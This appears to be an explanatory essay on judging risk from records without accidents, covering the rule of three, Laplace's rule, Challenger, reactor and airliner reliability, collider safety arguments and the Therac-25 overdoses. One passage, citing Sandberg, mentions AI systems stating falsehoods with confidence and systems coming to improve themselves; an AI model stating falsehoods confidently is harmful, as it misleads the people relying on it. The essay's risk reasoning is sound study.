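Using the limit as a cautious estimate can even hide a danger. James Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a trial programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. The rule of three put the false positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that limit in Bayes's rule gave just under a 2% chance that she was ill, while Winkler and colleagues got 5.3% with their best estimate of the rate. The limit gave the lower chance because a higher false positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of illness.

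### Laplace's rule

Anyone who wants an estimate from the record alone can turn to the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. He supposed that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally credible. After n trials without an accident, the chance of one on the next trial is then:

1 / (n + 2)

| Trials without an accident | 95% upper limit | Laplace's estimate for the next trial |
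|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003% |

With no trials, Laplace's rule gives 50%, the figure Alexander gave to "bloxors are greeblic", and with no better support. Winkler and colleagues point out that the rule's starting assumption puts half of a person's credence on values of p above 50%, which would be absurd for a dye or an airliner. Another standard way of representing ignorance roughly halves Laplace's estimate after a long record without accidents. The estimate therefore depends on a starting assumption that the record cannot settle, while the upper limit does not need one.

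Both rules assume that the trials are independent, that p is the same in each, and that the next trial resembles the past ones. Without that last assumption, neither rule applies to the future.

### Twenty-four flights

The Space Shuttle first flew in April 1981 and completed its first 24 missions without losing a vehicle. That record gives an upper limit of about 12% on the chance of losing a vehicle on each flight, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of about 4%. On the 25th mission, on 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch and all seven people on board died.

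The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

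The flights could hardly have settled the disagreement. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were right. Someone who initially found the two figures equally credible should have ended up only 56% confident in the managers' figure. Bringing the upper limit down to 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

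The managers therefore needed other evidence, and the best available contradicted them. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Each shuttle used two such rockets. Feynman allowed that the failure rate might be 1 in 50 for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but he thought 1 in 1,000 was probably not attainable. NASA officials replied that the count covered unmanned rockets, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

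The chance of one loss in 25 flights was about 20% using the engineers' figure and about 1 in 4,000 using the managers', so the accident was almost 800 times as likely if the engineers were right. By the time NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights.

### The damage behind the clean record

Feynman also noted that if the true risk were much higher than 1 in 100,000, troubles and near failures would probably appear before a disaster, and they did. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of the shuttle's boosters, and the designers expected that hot gas would never touch them. The shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a vehicle, but a flight-by-flight table in Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) shows that hot gas had burned, blown past or heated a booster seal on 14 of those missions, including 12 of the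 last 15.

In a 1977 test, before the first flight, engineers filled a booster case with pressurized water and found that the joint bent open when it should have closed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the design unacceptable. In 1982 NASA accepted that it could not rely on the second ring as a backup, but many managers kept treating it as one. As the damage got worse, NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, raised the amount they considered acceptable. On one flight in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, although a recent model had predicted a maximum of 0.070.

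In a test, a ring failed only when it was cut three times as deep as the erosion on an earlier flight. Officials were reassured by this and called it a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. Nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights, so nobody could predict how deep it would be on the next one.

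### The call about the cold

On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F at the planned launch time. The coldest previous launch, in January 1985, had a joint temperature of 53°F, and soot had blown past the main seal in four of its joints. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the gap in time. That evening they told NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the Presidential Commission that NASA had asked him during the call to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and knew only that the launch would be "away from goodness in the current data base". Somebody pointed out that soot had also blown past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had much more of it, but he had no further data. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but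 would not launch against the company's advice.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation. Boisjoly said the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, the opposite of the usual practice. Lund said much the same: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

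They had no proof, but they had better evidence than anyone on the call used. The managers had looked only at the temperatures of the flights with damaged seals, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F without any obvious pattern. The commission included the flights without damage and found that seals were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. These figures are for the joints between segments, the kind that failed. The boosters from one of the warm flights sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250.

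A chart of only the damaged flights cannot show whether cold makes damage more likely, because that requires a comparison with the undamaged flights. The commission found that Thiokol, like NASA, had not made this comparison, so the omission was not only NASA's fault.

The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later fitted a model to the 23 earlier launches from which crews had recovered the boosters. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure at 31°F, the temperature of the joint at launch. Waiting until it was 60°F would have cut that to about 2%. They had the benefit of knowing which part had failed, and they had to extend their curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. But the data existed on the night of the call. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern because nobody had done the calculation, and others treated the lack of a number as a weakness in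 the concern.

The decision did not require an exact figure. A few days' delay is a small loss compared with seven lives and a spacecraft, so waiting was the better choice at a 13% probability of disaster and would have been even at 2%. Under the same model, *Challenger* could well have flown safely that morning, but launching would still have been a bad decision.

### Doubt about the safety case

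NASA's managers relied on more than the flight record, and so do the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants. They also argue from design, analysis and testing that the failure rate is below some very small figure. Accidents sometimes show that such an argument was wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) works out how to combine a clean record with an argument that people only partly trust.

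A "demand" is an occasion on which a system has to work, such as a flight. Suppose a safety argument puts an aircraft's accident rate at no more than 1 in a million flights, and people are 90% confident in the argument. If it is wrong, the rate could be anything, and in the worst case the first flight is certain to crash. Bishop and colleagues point out that the only safe upper bound on that flight's risk is therefore about 10%. Improving the argument's figure to 1 in a billion would barely lower that bound, because nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the argument is wrong.

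Safe operation then reduces the bound. Take their main example, in which people are 80% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. After 1,000 demands without an accident, the 20% doubt is much less alarming than it was. If the true rate were 1 in 10, there would almost certainly have been an accident by now. If it were 1 in 50,000, it would hardly matter. The most worrying possibility still standing is a rate of about 1 in 1,000, which would have had a 37% chance of producing this record. By Bayes's rule, the credence in that possibility falls from 20% to about 8.5%. The chance of an accident on the next demand is then at most:

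0.085 × 1/1,000 + 0.915 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1/10,600

So about 1,000 accident-free demands bring the expected rate below 1 in 10,000, still ten times the rate claimed in the safety argument. Under Laplace's rule, which ignores that argument, reaching the same rate would take about 10,000 demands. A safety argument that people trust only 80% therefore cuts the number of demands needed by about a factor of ten. Further accident-free demands bring the bound closer to 1 in 100,000 but never quite to it.

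The 80% is the weak point because, without a base rate, it is another probability that somebody has to justify. Bishop and colleagues want industries to get that base rate by studying how often their past safety claims proved wrong.

### Jetliners and reactors

Nuclear regulators often rely on calculated failure rates that no existing record could confirm. Downer and Ramana (2020) report in *Empires built on sand* that official assessments now commonly estimate that a reactor would operate for more than a million years between catastrophic failures. By the rule of three, supporting a rate of 1 in a million per reactor-year would take 3 million reactor-years without such a failure. The world's roughly 400 operating reactors would take about 7,500 years to accumulate that record.

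Defenders of nuclear power sometimes reply that aircraft regulators claim equally extreme reliability, and that jetliners have achieved it. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, agrees that they have, but argues that calculation isn't the reason. A critical aircraft system has to average a billion hours between failures, and testing one copy for that long would take 114,000 years. So engineers test parts separately and combine the results. If two parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and either can do the job alone, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But this holds only if the parts fail independently, and one flock of birds can disable two of a jetliner's engines.

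In Downer's account, regulators can trust the figure for a new jetliner because its design differs little from earlier ones. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and usually adopt new materials and controls only after air forces have tried them for decades. They also investigate each crash and correct what caused it. Modern airliners have rounded windows because two Comets broke up in 1954 after cracks spread from the corners of their square windows. Regulators can therefore judge a new model using the record of many millions of flights by very similar aircraft.

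Downer uses Concorde, whose design departed sharply from earlier airliners, as his test case. It had one fatal crash in 27 years but made only about 50,000 flights, and he concludes that it was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jetliners. One crash is too little evidence to establish an exact rate. His broader point still holds, because even 50,000 flights without a fatal crash would have left an upper limit of about 1 crash in 17,000 flights, far too high to show that Concorde was as safe as other airliners.

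Reactors present the same problem as Concorde because they are few, their designs differ widely, and builders adapt each one to its site. They have also had accidents, and Downer cites estimates of one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. The industry replies that Chernobyl and Fukushima are weak evidence about reactors of other designs. Downer observes that, if so, the safe years of those other designs are equally weak evidence about a new one.

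Downer argues that reactors are probably less reliable than their assessments predict, because engineers have had fewer failures to learn from. The historical accident rate supports this for reactors in general, but it does not give a figure for any particular new design.

### Changed conditions and missing witnesses

A record covers only the conditions in which it was made. Downer mentions that the American army had good reliability data for its infantry rifles, but humidity and changes in soldiers' discipline made much of it useless in Vietnam. *Challenger*'s managers had 24 safe flights, but only four were at 63°F or below, and those four on their own give an upper limit of 53%. They had none near 31°F, so the upper limit there was 100%. Clifford's ship was also older on each new voyage. Anyone who relies on a record has to say which past trials were enough like the next one to count,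 and the more strictly they choose, the higher the upper limit.

A record without accidents has another limit, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Feynman compared the shuttle flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort about the next. In that game, though, onlookers can count the players who die, just as a harbour clerk can count the ships that never return.

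If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50% chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone on the planet, about one would still have historians after ten centuries. If the chance were 1% per century, about 900 would. In both cases, any planet that still has historians is certain to have a record without such a disaster. The likelihood ratio of that record is therefore 1, and the rule of three does not apply.

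Philosophers disagree about whether the historians can learn anything from their own survival. Some count it as evidence of a low risk, because if the risk were 50% per century, the historians would very probably not exist. Others reply that the historians could never have observed anything else. The historians can avoid the dispute by using evidence that would look the same whether or not their ancestors had been lucky. For example, they could estimate how often large asteroids strike by counting craters on a nearby moon where nobody lives.

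## Allowing for mistakes in an argument that something is safe

As Bishop and colleagues showed, a 10% doubt about an aircraft's safety argument can matter more than anything in the argument. When the claimed risk is tiny, a much smaller doubt has the same effect. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point about disasters that could kill billions of people. Suppose experts report that such a disaster has a probability of 1 in a billion. That is its probability if their argument is sound. The figure cannot fully allow for mistakes in the argument, because any allowance would itself be part of the argument and could be mistaken too.

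Write X for "the disaster happens" and A for "the argument is sound". If the disaster happens, the argument was either sound or flawed, so:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one of them, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. With a vertical bar for "given", this becomes:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

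The experts have supplied only P(X|A). In Ord and colleagues' example the argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and even if it is flawed the chance of disaster is only 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

That is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. As with the aircraft, nearly all of the total comes from the chance of a flaw, so it would hardly change even if the experts had declared the disaster impossible. For ordinary risks the correction is small. If a surgeon's report gives a 10% chance of complications and has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the corrected figure is between 9.99% and 10.09%.

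P(X|not A) is the hardest of these figures to justify. If a proof that a bridge is safe contains a mistake, the bridge may still be safe, but the proof gives no reason for confidence, so readers are back to the credence they had before seeing it. If we use that earlier credence for P(X|not A), an argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw can lower anyone's credence by a factor of at most about 1,000. A credence of 1 in 1,000 would fall to about 1 in a million, and a credence of 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion.

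### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. To find the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, astronomers take a theory of gravity, build a model by deciding which bodies to include and where they are, and then calculate the paths. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for asteroids but not for electrons in atoms. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, and if slips in calculation are unrelated to the other two, then:

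P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age, is an example of a failed theory. Kelvin did not allow for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody knew about then, so checking his arithmetic would not have exposed the problem.

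They also collected what error rates they could find. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, but one statistical study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug roughly 1 to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

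These rates are only a rough guide to safety reports. A rounding error seldom reverses a conclusion, and physicists checking whether an experiment could destroy the world presumably take more care than the average author. But journals also fail to retract many seriously flawed papers. The rates make 1 in 1,000 a reasonable guess for the chance that a careful published argument is flawed, and give no support for a figure as low as 1 in a billion.

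### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, physicists working on the first atomic bombs considered whether the heat of an explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to fuse more until the whole atmosphere burned. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk. Emil Konopinski calculated that it could not happen, and further work by Hans Bethe and Edward Teller appeared to confirm his result before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

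Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 report. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. The losses were larger at every temperature, so any burning would die out. They were right, but the physicist Adrian Kent notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that they allowed a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some more complicated way, and called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. At Trinity, the flash was bigger and longer than James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, had expected, and his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire.

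People often repeat that the physicists put the chance of this at three in a million. Kent traced the figure to an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, fourteen years after the test. In her account, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and calculation showed that it was slightly less. The 1946 report contains no probability, and Kent could not derive one from it. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through a colleague in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large. Compton seems never to have corrected Buck's account, so he may well have given her the figure, but nobody has found a calculation behind it.

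### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model. The designers understood the physics, but they had left out a reaction of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the bomb's fuel, and that reaction supplied most of the energy.

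Both calculations depended on someone thinking of every reaction that mattered. The ignition argument was less sensitive to omissions, because a missing reaction would have changed its conclusion only if it released enough energy to outweigh the losses, while any sizeable omission would spoil the Bravo prediction. Still, Castle Bravo shows that a capable team with strong reasons to be careful can leave out the most important part of the problem, which nobody could have learned safely from a mistake in the ignition calculation.

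### "It can't happen"

An experiment's result can also be right for its own conditions but wrong for the conditions people care about. Anders Sandberg, a co-author of *Probing the Improbable*, discusses an example in his blog post *Don't Worry*, named after a 1940 *Scientific American* article. Newspapers had been asking whether uranium experiments might blow up New York. The article reported that French physicists had started a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium under water, and that it had died out because the neutrons it released moved too fast to split many more atoms. The French team warned that the reaction might die out only in their own set-up, but according to the article, most scientists thought it very likely that the same would happen in general.

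Five years later there were atomic bombs. Engineers had learned to build reactors by slowing the neutrons down, and bombs by using material that fast neutrons could split. The French result was correct, but it described an arrangement that people could change and had strong reasons to change.

Sandberg suggests that evidence of impossibility carries over to new conditions if nobody can alter the conditions, if the result extends smoothly beyond them, or if the impossibility is relevant to the risk. The third looks more like a requirement in every case than an alternative to the other two, as Sandberg's own example shows. It may be impossible to stop AI systems from sometimes stating falsehoods with confidence, but people do that too and can still be dangerous. He also thinks many claims that AI will stay safe resemble the 1940 article, because they assume that systems will remain too unreliable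 to improve themselves, and engineers can change that.

### Cosmic rays and the Brookhaven collider

Physicists faced the same problem of changed conditions in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start colliding gold nuclei in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. The main worry was strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that, unlike ordinary nuclei, contain many strange quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had consumed the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek, whose published comment on strangelets had helped start the alarm, called such a disaster "not plausible", but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how questions about the collider spread through the media anyway.

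The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the danger. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, gave theoretical reasons to doubt every step. For instance, strangelets would be cold and fragile, so expecting one to form in such a hot collision is like expecting an ice cube to form in a furnace.

They also had evidence that did not require a theory of how a strangelet would form. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include iron nuclei, and the Moon has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. Over five billion years, about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei have occurred there at relevant energies, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. The collider would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. If the two kinds of collision were alike, anyone could put an upper limit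 on the danger by counting the harmless collisions on the Moon, as with the voyages of Clifford's ship.

They differ in one important way. A cosmic ray strikes the Moon at nearly the speed of light, so whatever it creates flies onward and would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop and grow. When two beams meet head-on in a collider, the products can be almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by counting only one lunar collision in a million, which leaves 10^22. If the chance of disaster per collision were above 1 in 10^22, the Moon should have met at least one dangerous strangelet by now. The limit for ten years at Brookhaven is therefore:

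2 × 10^11 × 1/10^22 = 2 × 10^−11

That is 1 in 50 billion. This limit is slightly generous because, as Kent pointed out, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving if the risk were exactly that high. The 95% standard behind the rule of three would make the limit three times higher.

The limit also depends heavily on which cosmic-ray collisions resemble the ones at Brookhaven. Jaffe and colleagues calculated several versions of it. In the table, "gold" stands for all very heavy nuclei, and the last column is the limit multiplied by a world population of six billion, as Kent recommended.

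| Lunar collisions that count | Limit on disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energies | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| "Gold" on iron, at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, at Brookhaven's energies | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| "Gold" on iron, at Brookhaven's energies | none | no limit |

Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because they thought, on theoretical grounds, that strangelets were more likely to form at lower energies and that iron was heavy enough to stand in for gold. But for a reader who doubts both judgements, the Moon's survival is no evidence of safety.

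Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a limit on the chance of disaster that would hold even if strangelets formed only at rest relative to the collision, in which case none would survive on the Moon. They considered cosmic rays that collide nearly head-on in space. Any slow strangelets produced there would drift into the gas from which stars form and eventually make those stars explode. Since astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, they put the chance of disaster below 2 in a billion for each year of running. They concluded that the collider would be safe for 500 million years. Kent observed that they had misread their own result. Multiplying 2 in a billion by 500 million gives 1, so the limit would allow a disaster to be likely over that period.

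Jaffe and colleagues reported another gap that others had pointed out. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but not the millions of years it takes to form a star, would decay harmlessly in space but could still destroy a laboratory and everything around it. They conceded that observation alone could not provide a wholly satisfactory limit, and based their case on theory.

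Kent (2000) argued in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that anyone who claims a probability is below some limit must be at least that confident in every assumption behind the limit. Ord and colleagues made the same general point eight years later. They counted about 30 steps in the argument of Dar and colleagues. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that the argument was supposed to exclude.

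Kent also objected to how the physicists described their results. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues said that limits as weak as roughly 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase they removed after Kent criticised it. The limit from exploding stars, 1 in 50 million over ten years, is consistent with 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He added that these are limits, not estimates. If the accepted physics is right, the danger is zero. He objected to the claim that the limits were reassuring without the theory.

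The problem of missing witnesses also applies to another possible disaster. Some physicists had speculated that a violent enough particle collision could tip empty space into a more stable state, and that the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its way. About 10^47 comparable cosmic-ray collisions have occurred close enough for their effects to have reached the Earth by now, but if one of them had triggered this change, nobody would be alive to report it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed this out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* and proposed a limit that avoids the bias. They reasoned that if such catastrophes were frequent, observers should expect to live on a planet that formed early. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they calculated that such catastrophes happen at most once per billion years.

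Ord and colleagues treat the bias as a real flaw in a safety case that the collider had already been operating under for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction may also be flawed. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that, on their own assumptions, the rate of catastrophes makes no difference to when observers' planets formed.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was built to reach higher energies, and people feared it would make microscopic black holes. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have hit the Earth more than 3 × 10^22 times, which is like running the LHC's whole planned programme about 100,000 times. The difference in speed mattered here too, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through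 the Earth, while a slow one made by the LHC might stay.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered with a series of arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. For the LHC to destroy the Earth in this way, several things would have to be true:

- Space would need extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. Otherwise the LHC could not make black holes.
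- The black holes would have to last. Physicists expect them to evaporate almost instantly, and more generally expect anything made from ordinary particles to be able to decay back into them.
- They would have to lose their electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived for billions of years. No known theory lets black holes shed their charge without also letting them evaporate.
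- They would have to grow quickly enough to do harm before the Sun dies anyway.

Giddings and Mangano spent most of their effort on the last condition. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar form. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the Earth would outlast the Sun's natural lifetime even with a black hole inside it. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, burnt-out stars so dense that they would stop even a fast, neutral black hole, yet astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together the arguments cover every possible distance. Giddings and Mangano made the more worrying assumption in each case, using the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside the stars.

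This argument is much better than counting collisions on the Earth. Giddings and Mangano identified the speed of the products as the condition that the collider would change, and found places where that speed made no difference. They only needed to know how a black hole pulls on matter some distance away, not what happens inside it. Missing witnesses are also not a problem, because astronomers can watch a distant star collapse and survive.

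Ord and colleagues praised this structure, but they did not think that the safety report should settle the matter. Suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the whole safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A), the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues said it would be overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument for it.

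But they gave no argument for a higher figure either. Someone who would have put the danger at 1 in a million before reading any report arrives at about 1 in 10 billion, which is less than one expected death. Someone who would have said 10% arrives at 1 in 100,000, or 65,000 expected deaths. The formula traces their disagreement to these earlier credences, but it doesn't show who is right. The earlier credence may also need adjusting, since a discovery that overturned several parts of the physics at once might itself make a disaster more likely. Ord and colleagues therefore showed that the safety report could not support a figure like 1 in a billion by itself, but not that the LHC was dangerous.

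### Whether any argument could reassure

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the danger is smaller than reported. Ord and colleagues accept this for risks in general. If experts put the chance of a disaster at 99.9%, doubts about their argument should lower it. But when the reported figure is 1 in a billion, correcting an error can lower it by no more than that, and can raise it by far more. The size of the increase depends on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If that is also about 1 in a billion, doubting the argument changes the estimate very little.

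Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so by this standard nobody could show that anything is safe. For example, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. For dangers where they don't cancel out, the remaining doubt only has to be small compared with the stakes, and additional arguments for safety can reduce it. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a million.

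Flaws in different safety arguments are rarely unrelated. Giddings and Mangano's arguments appear in one paper and share much of their physics, so a single misunderstanding could damage several of them. Kent made a similar point about Brookhaven, where the limits from the Moon and the stars relied on some of the same theory they were supposed to back up.

Ord and colleagues' own argument could be flawed too, and they did the sum. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the reported 1 in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that 1 in a million is correct still gives:

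0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/10,000,000

That is a hundred times the reported figure, so even a reader who thinks they are probably mistaken has a reason to want the safety report checked. They recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while a second tries to show that the danger is real. Kent wrote his 2000 paper as a contribution to that second team, but by then Brookhaven had reassured the public.

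## Judging a danger when no mechanism is known

The physicists who worried about strangelets could describe a disaster step by step but had never seen one. Doctors and engineers more often find that something seems to be hurting people, but nobody can explain how. Others then reply that a harm nobody can explain is probably not real, or has some other cause.

How strongly a failure to find a mechanism counts against a danger depends on how likely the search was to find one if the danger were real. Suppose a cyclist gives even odds that her bicycle has a dangerous fault, and a mechanic who would find 95% of such faults finds none. Ignoring false positives, her credence falls from 50% to about 5%. Suppose she also gives even odds that a new drug is causing her headaches, and that pharmacologists can explain only 30% of real side effects. If they can't explain this one, her credence falls only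 to about 41%. Not knowing a mechanism is strong evidence against a danger only when people understand the system well enough that they would expect to know it.

The judgment also depends on what other evidence people have. They may have a pattern of harm without a known mechanism, a mechanism without any observed harm, or neither.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Hospitals installed eleven, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

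The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. The beam hit a target, and a filter evened out and weakened the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it would hit the patient at almost full strength. All such two-mode machines had this basic hazard, and the earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical locks to guard against it. In the Therac-25, AECL left much of that protection to software that one person had written over several years.

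In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of smaller failures. The analysts put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, but justified neither figure. They counted only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random interference, and left out any remaining programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. Even accurate figures would therefore not have shown how likely a programming error was.

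On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" when a radiation therapy machine came on. She told the technician, "You burned me", and he or she replied that this was not possible. About two weeks later the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, noticed matching redness on her back, as though the burn had gone through her. He asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it, which would have explained the injury. AECL's engineers said it could not. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. A typical dose is about 200 rads. She lost a breast and the use of her arm.

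In July a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped after five seconds and showed that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and tried four more times with the same result. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It redesigned that part and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet it told the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that it could only suspect what had caused the accident, so it could not have known that a repeat was now 100,000 times less likely.

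In December a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip. The staff wondered whether her heating pad had caused them and X-rayed it, but the wires did not match the stripes. They wrote to AECL, which sent back two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have overdosed her and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital settled on "cause unknown". Its physicist later said the staff had not believed she was overdosed because AECL had told them about the 100,000-fold improvement.

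By March 1986 a hospital in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 without a serious accident. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk of up to 0.6% per patient. On 21 March an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, went back to correct it, and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and displayed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units she had requested. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she could not know that the patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. She pressed the key to proceed. The second dose hit him as he was getting up to find help, and he died five months later.

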